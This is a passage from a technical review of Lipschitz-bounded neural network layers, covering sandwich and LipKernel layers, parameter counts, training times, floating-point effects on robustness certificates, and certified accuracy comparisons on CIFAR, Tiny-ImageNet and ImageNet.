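In a circular convolution, a window at the right edge of a photograph also includes pixels from the left edge, even though the two edges are unrelated. Ordinary networks usually surround the image with zeros instead. Wang and Manchester assume circular convolutions for simplicity and note that they can be related to plain ones. For instance, a border of zeros around the image would prevent a window from covering opposite edges at once. Adding the border does not change the distance between two images, and cropping the outputs cannot increase the distance between them, so the bound would still hold, but the transform would be larger.

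Many image networks also shrink the image with stride-2 convolutions, which compute the output only at every second pixel in each direction. Because they discard positions, these are not circular convolutions, so Wang and Manchester emulate them with a method from Trockman and Kolter. The method rearranges every 2 × 2 block of pixels into a single pixel with four times as many channels. A 32 × 32 image with 32 channels becomes a 16 × 16 image with 128 channels, and an ordinary sandwich convolution then reduces the channels to 32 again. The rearrangement only moves numbers around, so it preserves distances exactly. It also reduces the layer's computation, because a 16 × 16 image needs only 16 × 9 = 144 inversions.

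### Counting parameters

A dense sandwich layer with p inputs and q outputs has q² parameters in X, pq in Y, and q each in d and b, totaling q² + pq + 2q. An ordinary dense layer has pq + q. With equal input and output widths, the sandwich layer has exactly twice as many. A sandwich layer that maps 4,096 inputs to 512 outputs has 12.5% more, because the size of X depends only on the output width. Slightly more than half of the parameters in X are redundant, because the layer uses X only through X − Xᵀ.

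To compare networks of similar size, Wang and Manchester narrowed their sandwich networks on MNIST. The ordinary network had hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 neurons, and the sandwich network had 190, 190 and 128. By the formulas above, the ordinary network has 300,938 parameters and the sandwich network about 300,400. With the ordinary network's widths, the sandwich network would have had about 449,000. On colour images, they instead widened the first dense layer of the ordinary and orthogonal networks by a quarter.

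The parameter count also doubles in convolutions. A 3 × 3 sandwich convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 73,856 parameters, compared with 36,928 for an ordinary one. This hardly affects the total in the image networks. The smallest sandwich network for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, has about 3 million parameters, and roughly 2.9 million of them are in its dense layers.

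### Training time

Wang and Manchester timed one epoch, a single pass through the training images, on an Nvidia A5000 graphics card. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and its 64 × 64 images each have four times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-100. Each entry gives the number of parameters in millions and the time in seconds.

| Layer | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, large | Tiny-ImageNet, small | Tiny-ImageNet, medium |
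|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 3M, 19 s | 12M, 23 s | 48M, 78 s | 10M, 60 s | 37M, 139 s |
| Orthogonal | 3M, 20 s | 12M, 22 s | 48M, 55 s | 11M, 57 s | 43M, 89 s |
| AOL | 3M, 18 s | 12M, 21 s | 48M, 73 s | 11M, 62 s | 43M, 270 s |
| SLL | 41M, 29 s | 78M, 52 s | 118M, 121 s | 165M, 203 s | 314M, 363 s |

The small and medium sandwich networks for CIFAR-100 trained about as fast as the orthogonal ones, but the difference grew with network size. The large sandwich network took 42% longer per epoch than its orthogonal counterpart, and the medium one for Tiny-ImageNet took 56% longer. This is plausible because a sandwich convolution applies two linear maps, while an orthogonal one applies only one. Large dense layers also add to the training time, since the large CIFAR-100 network has two dense layers that each invert a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix at every update.

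AOL layers need no matrix inverses, yet the medium AOL network was the slowest of the three similarly sized networks on Tiny-ImageNet. AOL layers do not support strides, so Wang and Manchester ran all the convolutions at full resolution and shrank the image only at the end.

The comparison with SLL is harder to interpret because the SLL networks are much larger. Per parameter, SLL is faster. Its 41-million-parameter network took 29 seconds per epoch, while the 48-million-parameter sandwich network took 78. The sandwich layer has the advantage only if a smaller sandwich network is accurate enough. In these tests, the medium sandwich network was more accurate than the largest SLL network and took about a fifth of the time.

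All these networks trained for 100 epochs, so the large sandwich network needed a little over two hours. The earlier method, which solves semidefinite programs during training, took 111 seconds per program for a network with 50 hidden neurons. Wang and Manchester give no times for an unconstrained network, so we can't tell from their paper how much the Lipschitz guarantee adds to training time.

### Running a trained network

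Dense sandwich layers merge into ordinary weight matrices after training, so a trained dense network runs at the same speed as an ordinary one of the same widths. Merging is less convenient for convolutional layers, because transforming the matrices at all the frequencies back into a kernel generally produces one that covers the entire image, even though the free parameters were 3 × 3 kernels.

The matrix inverse causes this spreading. Take the filter that adds half of the previous value to each value, yᵢ = xᵢ + ½xᵢ₋₁. To undo it, one has to compute

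xᵢ = yᵢ − ½yᵢ₋₁ + ¼yᵢ₋₂ − ⅛yᵢ₋₃ + …,

which reaches back over the whole signal. The Cayley transform contains such an inverse. On a 32 × 32 image, a full-size kernel has 1,024 positions instead of 9, so applying it directly takes about 114 times as many multiplications as a 3 × 3 kernel. Brau and colleagues call this prohibitive and note that spectral methods therefore stay on the frequency side and transform the signal back and forth, at inference too.

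The frequency matrices do not change after training, so a program can store them. For the layer with 64 channels, A and B contain about 8.9 million real numbers, about 240 times as many as a 3 × 3 kernel. Applying them takes about 18 million multiplications per image, plus the transforms, which is less than the 38 million for an ordinary convolution. A program that recomputes the matrices for every image must also repeat the 570 million multiplications for the inverses.

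The stored matrices are valid for only one image size. In their 2023 paper on one-dimensional signals such as heart recordings, Pauli and colleagues give this as a reason to look for a different parameterization. Their parameterization does not depend on the signal's length and works even on a signal with no fixed end.

### Kernels from a state-space form

*LipKernel*, by Pauli and colleagues, extends that approach to images. It constructs the small kernel itself, so the trained network consists of standard convolutions. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers describe a filter by what it has to remember. A one-dimensional convolution with kernel K₀, …, K_r processes its input u one position at a time and keeps the last r inputs in a memory m:

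mᵢ₊₁ = Amᵢ + Buᵢ,  vᵢ = Cmᵢ + Duᵢ + b.

This is a state-space form, in which the letters A, B, C and D are unrelated to the factors of the sandwich layer. A and B contain only zeros and ones, which move each new input into the memory and remove the oldest one. The weights are in C = [K_r … K₁] and D = K₀.

To bound such a layer, one assigns an energy ΔmᵀPΔm to the difference between the memories in two runs, with P a positive definite matrix. For a 1-Lipschitz layer, the requirement at every position is

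‖Δzᵢ‖² + energy afterwards ≤ ‖Δuᵢ‖² + energy before,

where Δz is the difference after the activation. Summed over all positions, the energies cancel except for the first, which is zero because both memories start empty, and the last, which is never negative. So the output differences are no larger in total than the input differences. In the full method, each layer measures distance with its own matrix, as the pivots do in a dense sandwich network.

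For example, the filter vᵢ = ½uᵢ + ½uᵢ₋₁ has a memory of one number, and P = ½ works. The change Δz is at most |Δu + Δm|/2, so its square is at most (Δu² + Δm²)/2. Adding the new energy Δu²/2 gives at most Δu² + Δm²/2, which is exactly the amount allowed.

Training needs a formula that always yields a suitable P. In one dimension, P is the inverse of

T = Σₖ Aᵏ(BX⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Aᵀ)ᵏ,

where X measures distance at the layer's input, H is a free matrix and ε is a small positive number. The sum is finite because every input drops out of the memory after r steps. In the example, T = 1 + h² + ε, and h² + ε = 1 gives P = ½. The kernel then follows from the same formula as the weights of a dense sandwich layer, with a square root of a matrix built from P and X in place of the previous layer's factor.

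A convolution over images has two memories, one for each direction, and one of them evolves independently of the other. The equation that determines P has no general solution in two dimensions, but Pauli and colleagues use this independence to solve for the independent memory first and then for the other. Most of the kernel's rows are free parameters, and the Cayley transform determines the remaining row. To keep a matrix positive definite, they use the weighted row sums from SLL. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the construction excludes some multipliers that the matrix inequality would allow.

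Pauli and colleagues timed single layers with random weights on a notebook computer with an i7 processor, varying the number of channels, the image size and the kernel size. LipKernel layers took between less than 1 millisecond and about 100 milliseconds. Sandwich and orthogonal layers took from around 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds, two to three orders of magnitude longer. In robots and other real-time systems, which Pauli and colleagues have in mind, the slower layers could mean one decision every ten seconds instead of 100 per second.

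The size of this gap probably depends on how the Fourier layers were run. Pauli and colleagues describe matrix inversion as part of inference for a sandwich layer, but Brau and colleagues point out that the results can be stored. By the operation counts above, storing them would remove most of the arithmetic. Even then, LipKernel would not need the transforms or the large stored matrices.

LipKernel is also more flexible. It handles zero padding, true strides and pooling layers (which replace a block of pixels by its average or maximum), whereas the published sandwich code accepts only images whose sides are powers of 2. LipKernel's speed advantage applies only after training, because each training step still involves matrix inverses and square roots. Pauli and colleagues report no training times.

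The evidence on accuracy is limited to MNIST, where LipKernel did slightly worse than the sandwich network. With a Lipschitz bound of 1 and two convolutional layers, LipKernel classified 96.6% of test images correctly and certified 95.6% at radius 36/255, compared with 97.3% and 96.3% for the sandwich network.

### Approximate inverses

The proofs behind all these layers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds. In a sandwich layer, rounding first affects the inverse in the Cayley transform, so AAᵀ + BBᵀ is only approximately I. The direct proof of the layer's bound still works with a small change. Its last step used the fact that [A B] never lengthens a vector. Without that assumption, the same steps give

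Lipschitz constant of the layer ≤ ‖AAᵀ + BBᵀ‖.

If this norm is 1.001 in each of six layers, the bound for the stack rises from 1 to about 1.006, and every certified radius shrinks by 0.6%. Errors in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, should normally be much smaller. The matrix I + Z never shrinks a vector, so its inverse cannot magnify errors by a large factor unless Z becomes very large. An iterative method that stops early could cause larger errors, but computing ‖AAᵀ + BBᵀ‖ after training would reveal them.

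That computation has to approach the norm from above. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM. After n rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then takes n more square roots. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and ½, whose norm is 3, the estimates are 3.0414 with no rounds, 3.0006 after one and 3.0000002 after two. The bound is still valid if the iteration stops early, though it is looser.

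While working on their certifier, Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the published code for GloRo, a training method from Leino and colleagues that estimates the norm of each weight matrix and multiplies the results. The most serious was a bug in the norm estimate. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but the code eventually returned tiny Lipschitz constants, which led to the false certificates mentioned in the first section. At a radius of 1.58, attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. A second bug certified any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius. Third, rounding turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights into zero.

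Sandwich layers avoid this weakness because γ is fixed in advance and they need no norm estimates. Their guarantee still depends on correct code. SLL needs no norm estimates either, but the faulty division in its first release broke its guarantee.

### Rounding in the network itself

Even with a correct γ and a flawless certifier, rounding in the network's own calculations can break the guarantee. A rounded output can jump by a small fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, so no value of γ, however large, is a Lipschitz constant for the function the computer actually evaluates.

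In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues to look for false certificates that arise this way. Murray found some in single-precision networks, but at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, which many programs use to save time, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, the largest still about a sixteenth of the usual test radius of 36/255. At the standard radii, Murray found no false certificate for any test image on the three normally trained networks.

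An attacker who controls the weights can exploit rounding error much more effectively. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output biases. The network computes almost the same function in exact arithmetic, but in single precision, rounding the large numbers loses small differences between scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but 24 of those certificates were false. On a similar CIFAR-10 network, at radius 0.141, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

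The same trick should work on a sandwich network, because its parameterization does not limit the biases. The certificate is therefore less trustworthy for a network downloaded from an unknown source than for one trained in-house.

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz bound and adds an upper limit on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the chosen radius. The margin must then cover both. The check takes milliseconds per image. It lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. The theory covers dense networks with activations that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU but not tanh. It therefore applies to a merged dense sandwich network with ReLU, but not to Fourier convolutions, whose transforms introduce rounding errors that the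 theory would have to bound separately.

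## Accuracy on image classification

Wang and Manchester ran two series of tests on colour photographs. In the first, they attacked trained networks and counted the images that were still classified correctly. In the second, they computed certificates. The two series used different inputs, architectures and last layers, so their figures cannot be compared with each other.

### Attacks on networks with normalized inputs

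The first series covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The attacks come from AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020), a standard collection of attack algorithms that need no tuning for each network. Accuracy measured under any attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

Before an image reaches the Lipschitz-bounded network, a fixed step subtracts each colour channel's average and divides by its standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations are about a quarter of the pixel range, so this step enlarges the differences between images and raises the Lipschitz bound on the full map from pixels to scores to about 4.1γ. The comparison between layer types is still fair because they all used the same step, but a network labelled γ = 1 in this series is not 1-Lipschitz with respect to the image's pixels.

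On CIFAR-10, Wang and Manchester trained each type of network with γ = 1, 10 and 100. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network with no bound. They show the results only as a plot. Sandwich networks were more accurate than AOL and orthogonal networks at every bound. SLL was slightly more accurate than the sandwich network, but it had 41 million parameters and the sandwich network had 3 million.

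For every layer type except AOL, some value of γ gave better accuracy on unaltered images than the ordinary network, but accuracy fell when γ was too small. Under the stronger attacks, of radius 72/255 and 108/255, the smallest γ gave the best accuracy for every layer type except AOL. Wang and Manchester report an improvement of nearly 60% over the ordinary network at radius 72/255.

The bound also made training smoother. In five runs with γ = 100 on CIFAR-10 and γ = 10 on CIFAR-100, the sandwich network got below the ordinary network's final test error in less than half as many epochs. The bounded networks improved steadily, while the ordinary network's test error seemed to fall, rise and fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

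The table gives the results on the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 (γ = 2) and Tiny-ImageNet (γ = 1), as percentages averaged over three runs. It lists each method's most accurate network and the small sandwich network.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 48M | 31.6 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Orthogonal | 48M | 52.2 | 42.5 | 34.3 | 27.4 |
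| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 118M | 54.8 | 44.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich, small | 3M | 54.2 | 44.3 | 35.5 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich, large | 48M | 57.5 | 48.5 | 40.2 | 32.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AOL | 11M | 17.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Orthogonal | 43M | 30.9 | 26.0 | 21.5 | 17.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 314M | 30.3 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 15.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich, small | 10M | 34.7 | 29.3 | 24.6 | 20.5 |
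| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich, medium | 37M | 35.0 | 29.9 | 25.3 | 21.4 |

The large sandwich network clearly leads on CIFAR-100, and the small one roughly matches an SLL network with about 40 times as many parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, both sandwich networks beat all the others at every radius.

The size of the lead is less certain than which layer is ahead. Wang and Manchester tried Lipschitz bounds γ between 0.5 and 16 and reported the one with the best robust accuracy at 36/255, but they do not mention using separate validation images to choose it. They report a single γ per dataset for all four layers, although AOL may have needed a different value because it had responded differently to γ on CIFAR-10.

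AOL networks can be much more accurate than the ones Wang and Manchester trained. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that a larger AOL network by Prach and Lampert certifies 33.7% of CIFAR-100 images at 36/255. Wang and Manchester's AOL network classified only 26.5% correctly under attack at that radius, so its certified accuracy could be no higher. The AOL rows in the table therefore probably reflect the architecture and the training more than the layer.

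### Temperature and offset

How wide a network's margins become depends on the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Prach and Lampert gave it two extra settings, a temperature t and an offset m:

loss = t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t)).

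Here F(x) is the vector of scores, and e_y has a 1 in the position of the true class y and zeros elsewhere. With only two classes and a margin M, this works out to

loss = t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

The offset sets the target margin, like the √2 cγ that Tsuzuku and colleagues add to the rival scores. The temperature t controls how abruptly the loss levels off around that target. As t shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches the hinge loss, max(0, m − M), which is zero once the margin M reaches m. With a larger t, increasing the margin beyond m still lowers the loss noticeably. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

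On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and Manchester used t = 0.25 and an offset of m = 3√2/2, or about 2.12. For a network with bound 1, a margin of 2.12 certifies a radius of 1.5, more than ten times the usual 36/255. A margin of 0.2 is just enough to certify 36/255, but in the two-class formula the loss still pushes it up with 99.95% of its full strength, compared with 31% without the offset. An offset this large favours large certified radii over accuracy on unaltered images.

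Changing γ has the same effect as changing these two settings. A network with bound γ is γ times a network with bound 1, and

(γF − m·e_y)/t = (F − (m/γ)·e_y)/(t/γ).

So apart from the size of the gradient steps, training with bound γ is the same as training with bound 1, offset m/γ and temperature t/γ. The search over γ in the first series was in effect a search over loss functions. This also explains why the smallest bound did best against strong attacks on CIFAR-10. Wang and Manchester trained those networks with the loss of Trockman and Kolter, which Brau and colleagues describe as a hinge loss, and a small γ makes its required margin harder to reach.

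If input normalization has about the same effect on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, the networks with γ = 2 in the first series had a bound of about 8, so the offset of 2.12 corresponds to a radius of only about 0.18. In the second series the bound was 1, so the same offset corresponds to a radius of 1.5. This difference is probably the main reason the large sandwich network classified 57.5% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly in the first series but only 46.3% in the second.

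### Last-layer normalization

In the second series, Wang and Manchester also replaced the network's final step with last-layer normalization, which Singla and colleagues introduced in 2022. It divides each row of the last weight matrix by its length, so every class has a weight vector wᵢ of length 1. The matrix can then have a spectral norm far above 1. For instance, the norm would be 10 if 100 classes all had the same weight vector.

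The certificate remains valid because it doesn't use this norm. Let h(x) be the signal that enters the last layer, which comes from a 1-Lipschitz network. The lead of class i over class j is (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h(x) plus a constant. A perturbation δ moves h(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so it changes the lead by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖δ‖. The prediction is therefore stable up to

certified radius = smallest value of (scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ over all rivals j.

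Every other class must be checked, because the runner-up does not always give the smallest ratio. Dividing by √2, as for an ordinary 1-Lipschitz classifier, would be wrong here because opposite unit vectors are a distance of 2 apart.

The pairwise formula helps most with similar classes, such as maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. If their weight vectors have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, a cap of 1 on the spectral norm limits each vector's length to 0.79 and ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ to 0.71. This is half of √2, so the usual formula would certify at most half the radius that the pairwise one does. A dataset with more classes is likely to have more such pairs, which fits Wang and Manchester's remark that the technique helps when there are many classes. Meunier and colleagues found that it greatly improved every method they tried on CIFAR-100, and they used it for all their networks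 on that dataset.

### Certified accuracy

For the certified tests, Wang and Manchester removed the input normalization, set the Lipschitz bound to 1 and built deeper networks than before, with nine sandwich layers for CIFAR-100 and eleven for Tiny-ImageNet. They compared these networks only with SLL. All accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
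|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, small | 41M | 44.9 | 34.7 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, extra large | 236M | 46.5 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL, small | 167M | 26.6 | 19.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL, extra large | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.0 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |

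Wang and Manchester write in their abstract that sandwich layers outperform previous approaches "on both empirical and certified robust accuracy". Under attack, sandwich layers were the most accurate on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but SLL was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. In certified accuracy, they led only on Tiny-ImageNet, where the sandwich network beat an SLL network 28 times its size. On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network had higher certified accuracy at every radius, and even the small one did better at 72/255 and 108/255. Wang and Manchester state plainly in the body of the paper that the larger SLL network did better, but they repeat the general claim in the conclusion.

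The certified results are better evidence of efficiency. On CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters came within 1.2 percentage points of the certified accuracy of an SLL network with 236 million parameters, at a perturbation radius of 36/255.

Even so, we can learn little about the layers themselves from the comparison, because the architectures are so different. SLL networks are deep and residual, whereas the sandwich networks are fairly shallow, with three wide dense layers. Wang and Manchester also copied the SLL figures in this table from Araujo and colleagues instead of training those networks themselves. They did so before the October 2023 correction, when the SLL code could still violate the Lipschitz guarantee.

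*LipNeXt* gives slightly different figures for the extra-large SLL networks, 36.7% on CIFAR-100 and 23.2% on Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, but the order is unchanged. The difference is larger on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, where the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024), by Prach, Brau and colleagues, lists 51.3% and *LipNeXt* lists 47.1%. The correction may explain the difference.

The sandwich figures are averages of three runs, and Wang and Manchester don't report how much the runs varied. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so the random choice of test images alone gives each figure a standard error of nearly half a percentage point. The leads of 1.2 and 1.7 points are not large compared with that error.

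The paper gives no certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, the dataset that Lipschitz researchers use most. Two later tables of certified results also have no CIFAR-10 figure for sandwich networks. The *LipNeXt* table lists eight earlier methods for CIFAR-10 but no sandwich network, although it repeats Wang and Manchester's figures for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The table in the technical appendix lists eleven CIFAR-10 results, none for a sandwich network.

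### A comparison under equal conditions

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven layers with the same architecture, loss and training time. They used the MaxMin activation and chose learning rates and weight decay by random search on validation images. Each network trained for up to 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. The table shows each layer's best certified accuracy at 36/255 across four network sizes, in percent.

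| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, matrix exponential (SOC) | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 |
| Convex potential | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 |
| Orthogonal, inverse square root (LOT) | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 |
| Orthogonal, Björck iteration (BCOP) | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 |
| Orthogonal, Cayley transform | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 |

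Wang and Manchester chose SLL as their certified baseline because it outperformed most earlier networks in tests by Araujo and colleagues. But under equal conditions, SLL tied for last place on CIFAR-100 and came sixth on Tiny-ImageNet, so beating it is weaker evidence for the sandwich layer than it seemed in 2023.

Prach and colleagues also tried the sandwich layer but left it out of the results because its gradients almost vanished in their architecture. In their smallest network, the gradient had size 0.18 at the final linear layer and 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ at the first convolution, according to the technical appendix. There were 26 layers in between, so each passed on about 60% of the gradient on average. A ReLU layer with half of its neurons off can easily lose this much. Even if the other half passes everything on, a gradient spread evenly over the neurons shrinks to √½, or 71%, of its size.

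If each layer kept 60% of the gradient, about 1% would remain after nine layers, but only about two parts in a million after 26. This could explain why Wang and Manchester had no such trouble with their shallower networks. Prach and colleagues also ran into numerical errors and tried a version without Ψ, which is redundant when the activation is ReLU. They give no accuracy for either version, so we can't tell from their study how well a shallower sandwich network would have done.

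They suspect that a layer's success depends mainly on how easily it can represent the identity map. SOC, convex potential and SLL layers can do this through something like a skip connection, and AOL and LOT layers start training close to the identity. BCOP and Cayley layers do neither and generally did worse. By this account, a deep stack of sandwich layers is at a disadvantage, because a sandwich layer with ReLU needs large biases to pass a signal through unchanged.

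### Newer certified networks

Certified accuracy has risen a good deal since 2023. That year, Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced LiResNet, a residual design that estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant with the power method instead of fixing it in advance, and adds the product of these constants to the training loss. Its loss, EMMA, adjusts the offset for each image and each rival class, so training requires the full margin only against rival classes that are close.

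Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, went back to orthogonal layers. Their network, BRONet, uses the weight matrix

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. V has fewer columns than rows, because a square V would always give W = −I. The matrix to invert has only as many rows as V has columns, so a narrow V saves computation. The formula is also exact. LOT relies on an iteration, and Lai and colleagues found that it can lose orthogonality when the starting weights are unfavourable. The price is that W is always symmetric, so a single layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix.

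Lai and colleagues designed their logit annealing loss around the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks. They prove a lower bound on such a network's margin loss on a training set, and the bound is higher for families of functions that are worse at fitting random labels. An earlier remedy by Singla and colleagues added a term that rewarded every correct prediction in proportion to its margin, but Lai and colleagues found that this term could dominate the gradient. Their loss instead gives less weight to images that already have a comfortable margin, so training can concentrate on the rest.

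Hu and colleagues use the optimizer to keep LipNeXt's weight matrices orthogonal. Each update multiplies a matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because the steps are small, the identity plus the next two to four terms of the power series usually approximate the exponential well enough. The approximation errors accumulate, so the program replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch.

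LipNeXt also has no convolutions in the usual sense. Hu and colleagues prove that a circular convolution on a single channel, with a kernel much smaller than the image, preserves all distances only if the kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel, with or without a change of sign. Their layer therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction, mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the shifts, and takes the absolute value of some of the results.

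The table compares these networks with Wang and Manchester's, all trained without generated images. The figures come from *LipNeXt* and are in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-100, unaltered | 36/255 | 108/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, unaltered | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich (26M and 39M) | 46.3 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 13.4 |
| LiResNet (83M) | 53.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 | 40.9 | 26.2 | 8.9 |
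| BRONet (68M and 75M) | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| LipNeXt (64M) | 53.3 | 41.3 | 21.8 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 15.2 |
| LipNeXt (256M) | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |

The sandwich networks are well behind on unaltered images and at a radius of 36/255. At 108/255, they tie with BRONet on CIFAR-100 and beat both BRONet and LiResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, with fewer parameters. A likely reason is the large offset in their loss, which trains them to certify images at large radii. AOL networks, for which Prach and Lampert developed this loss, show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, an AOL network from 2022 certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, more than the smaller LipNeXt network's 45.9%, but it classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with LipNeXt's 81.5%.

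### Generated images and scale

The best recent results also depend on extra training data. Researchers train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce new pictures like those in the dataset, then add the new pictures to the training set. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages, again from *LipNeXt*.

| Network | Generated images | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
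|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (68M) | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet (68M) | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (256M) | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt (256M) | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt (512M) | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

For BRONet, the generated images raise certified accuracy by 7.7 percentage points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255. The choice of layer makes much less difference. When Lai and colleagues trained networks with seven kinds of layer on generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.4% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100. The seven included SLL and Cayley layers but not sandwich layers.

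More data helps because large Lipschitz networks overfit. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

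The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 36/255 is now 55.2%, from the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with generated images. This is about 20 points higher than the 2023 sandwich network. Generated images alone added 7.1 points to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt and 8.9 to BRONet, so data probably accounts for over a third of the gap. The rest comes from architecture, loss and size. No sandwich network in these comparisons was trained with generated images or one of the newer losses, so it is unknown how much of the gap those changes would close.

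Scale matters most on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Lipschitz networks long performed poorly on it. The table gives accuracy in percent at the usual small radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
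| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

With generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of a LipNeXt network that has about 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt's gain is larger at a radius of 1, about seven times the previous radius, where the two-billion-parameter network certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. In tests on 400 of the classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going beyond 64 layers didn't help at all.

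Hu and colleagues trained these networks in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory. Brau and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, because rounding limits how close to orthogonal the weights can be.

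## Results in reinforcement learning and control

Unlike an image classifier, a network that controls a machine changes what it observes next with each action, so a small error can grow over time.

In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to learn a policy, a function from observations to actions, that collects as much reward as possible. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) tested Lipschitz-bounded policies on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and playing the video game Pong. As far as they knew, earlier researchers in the field had tried only spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm.

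### Swinging up a pendulum

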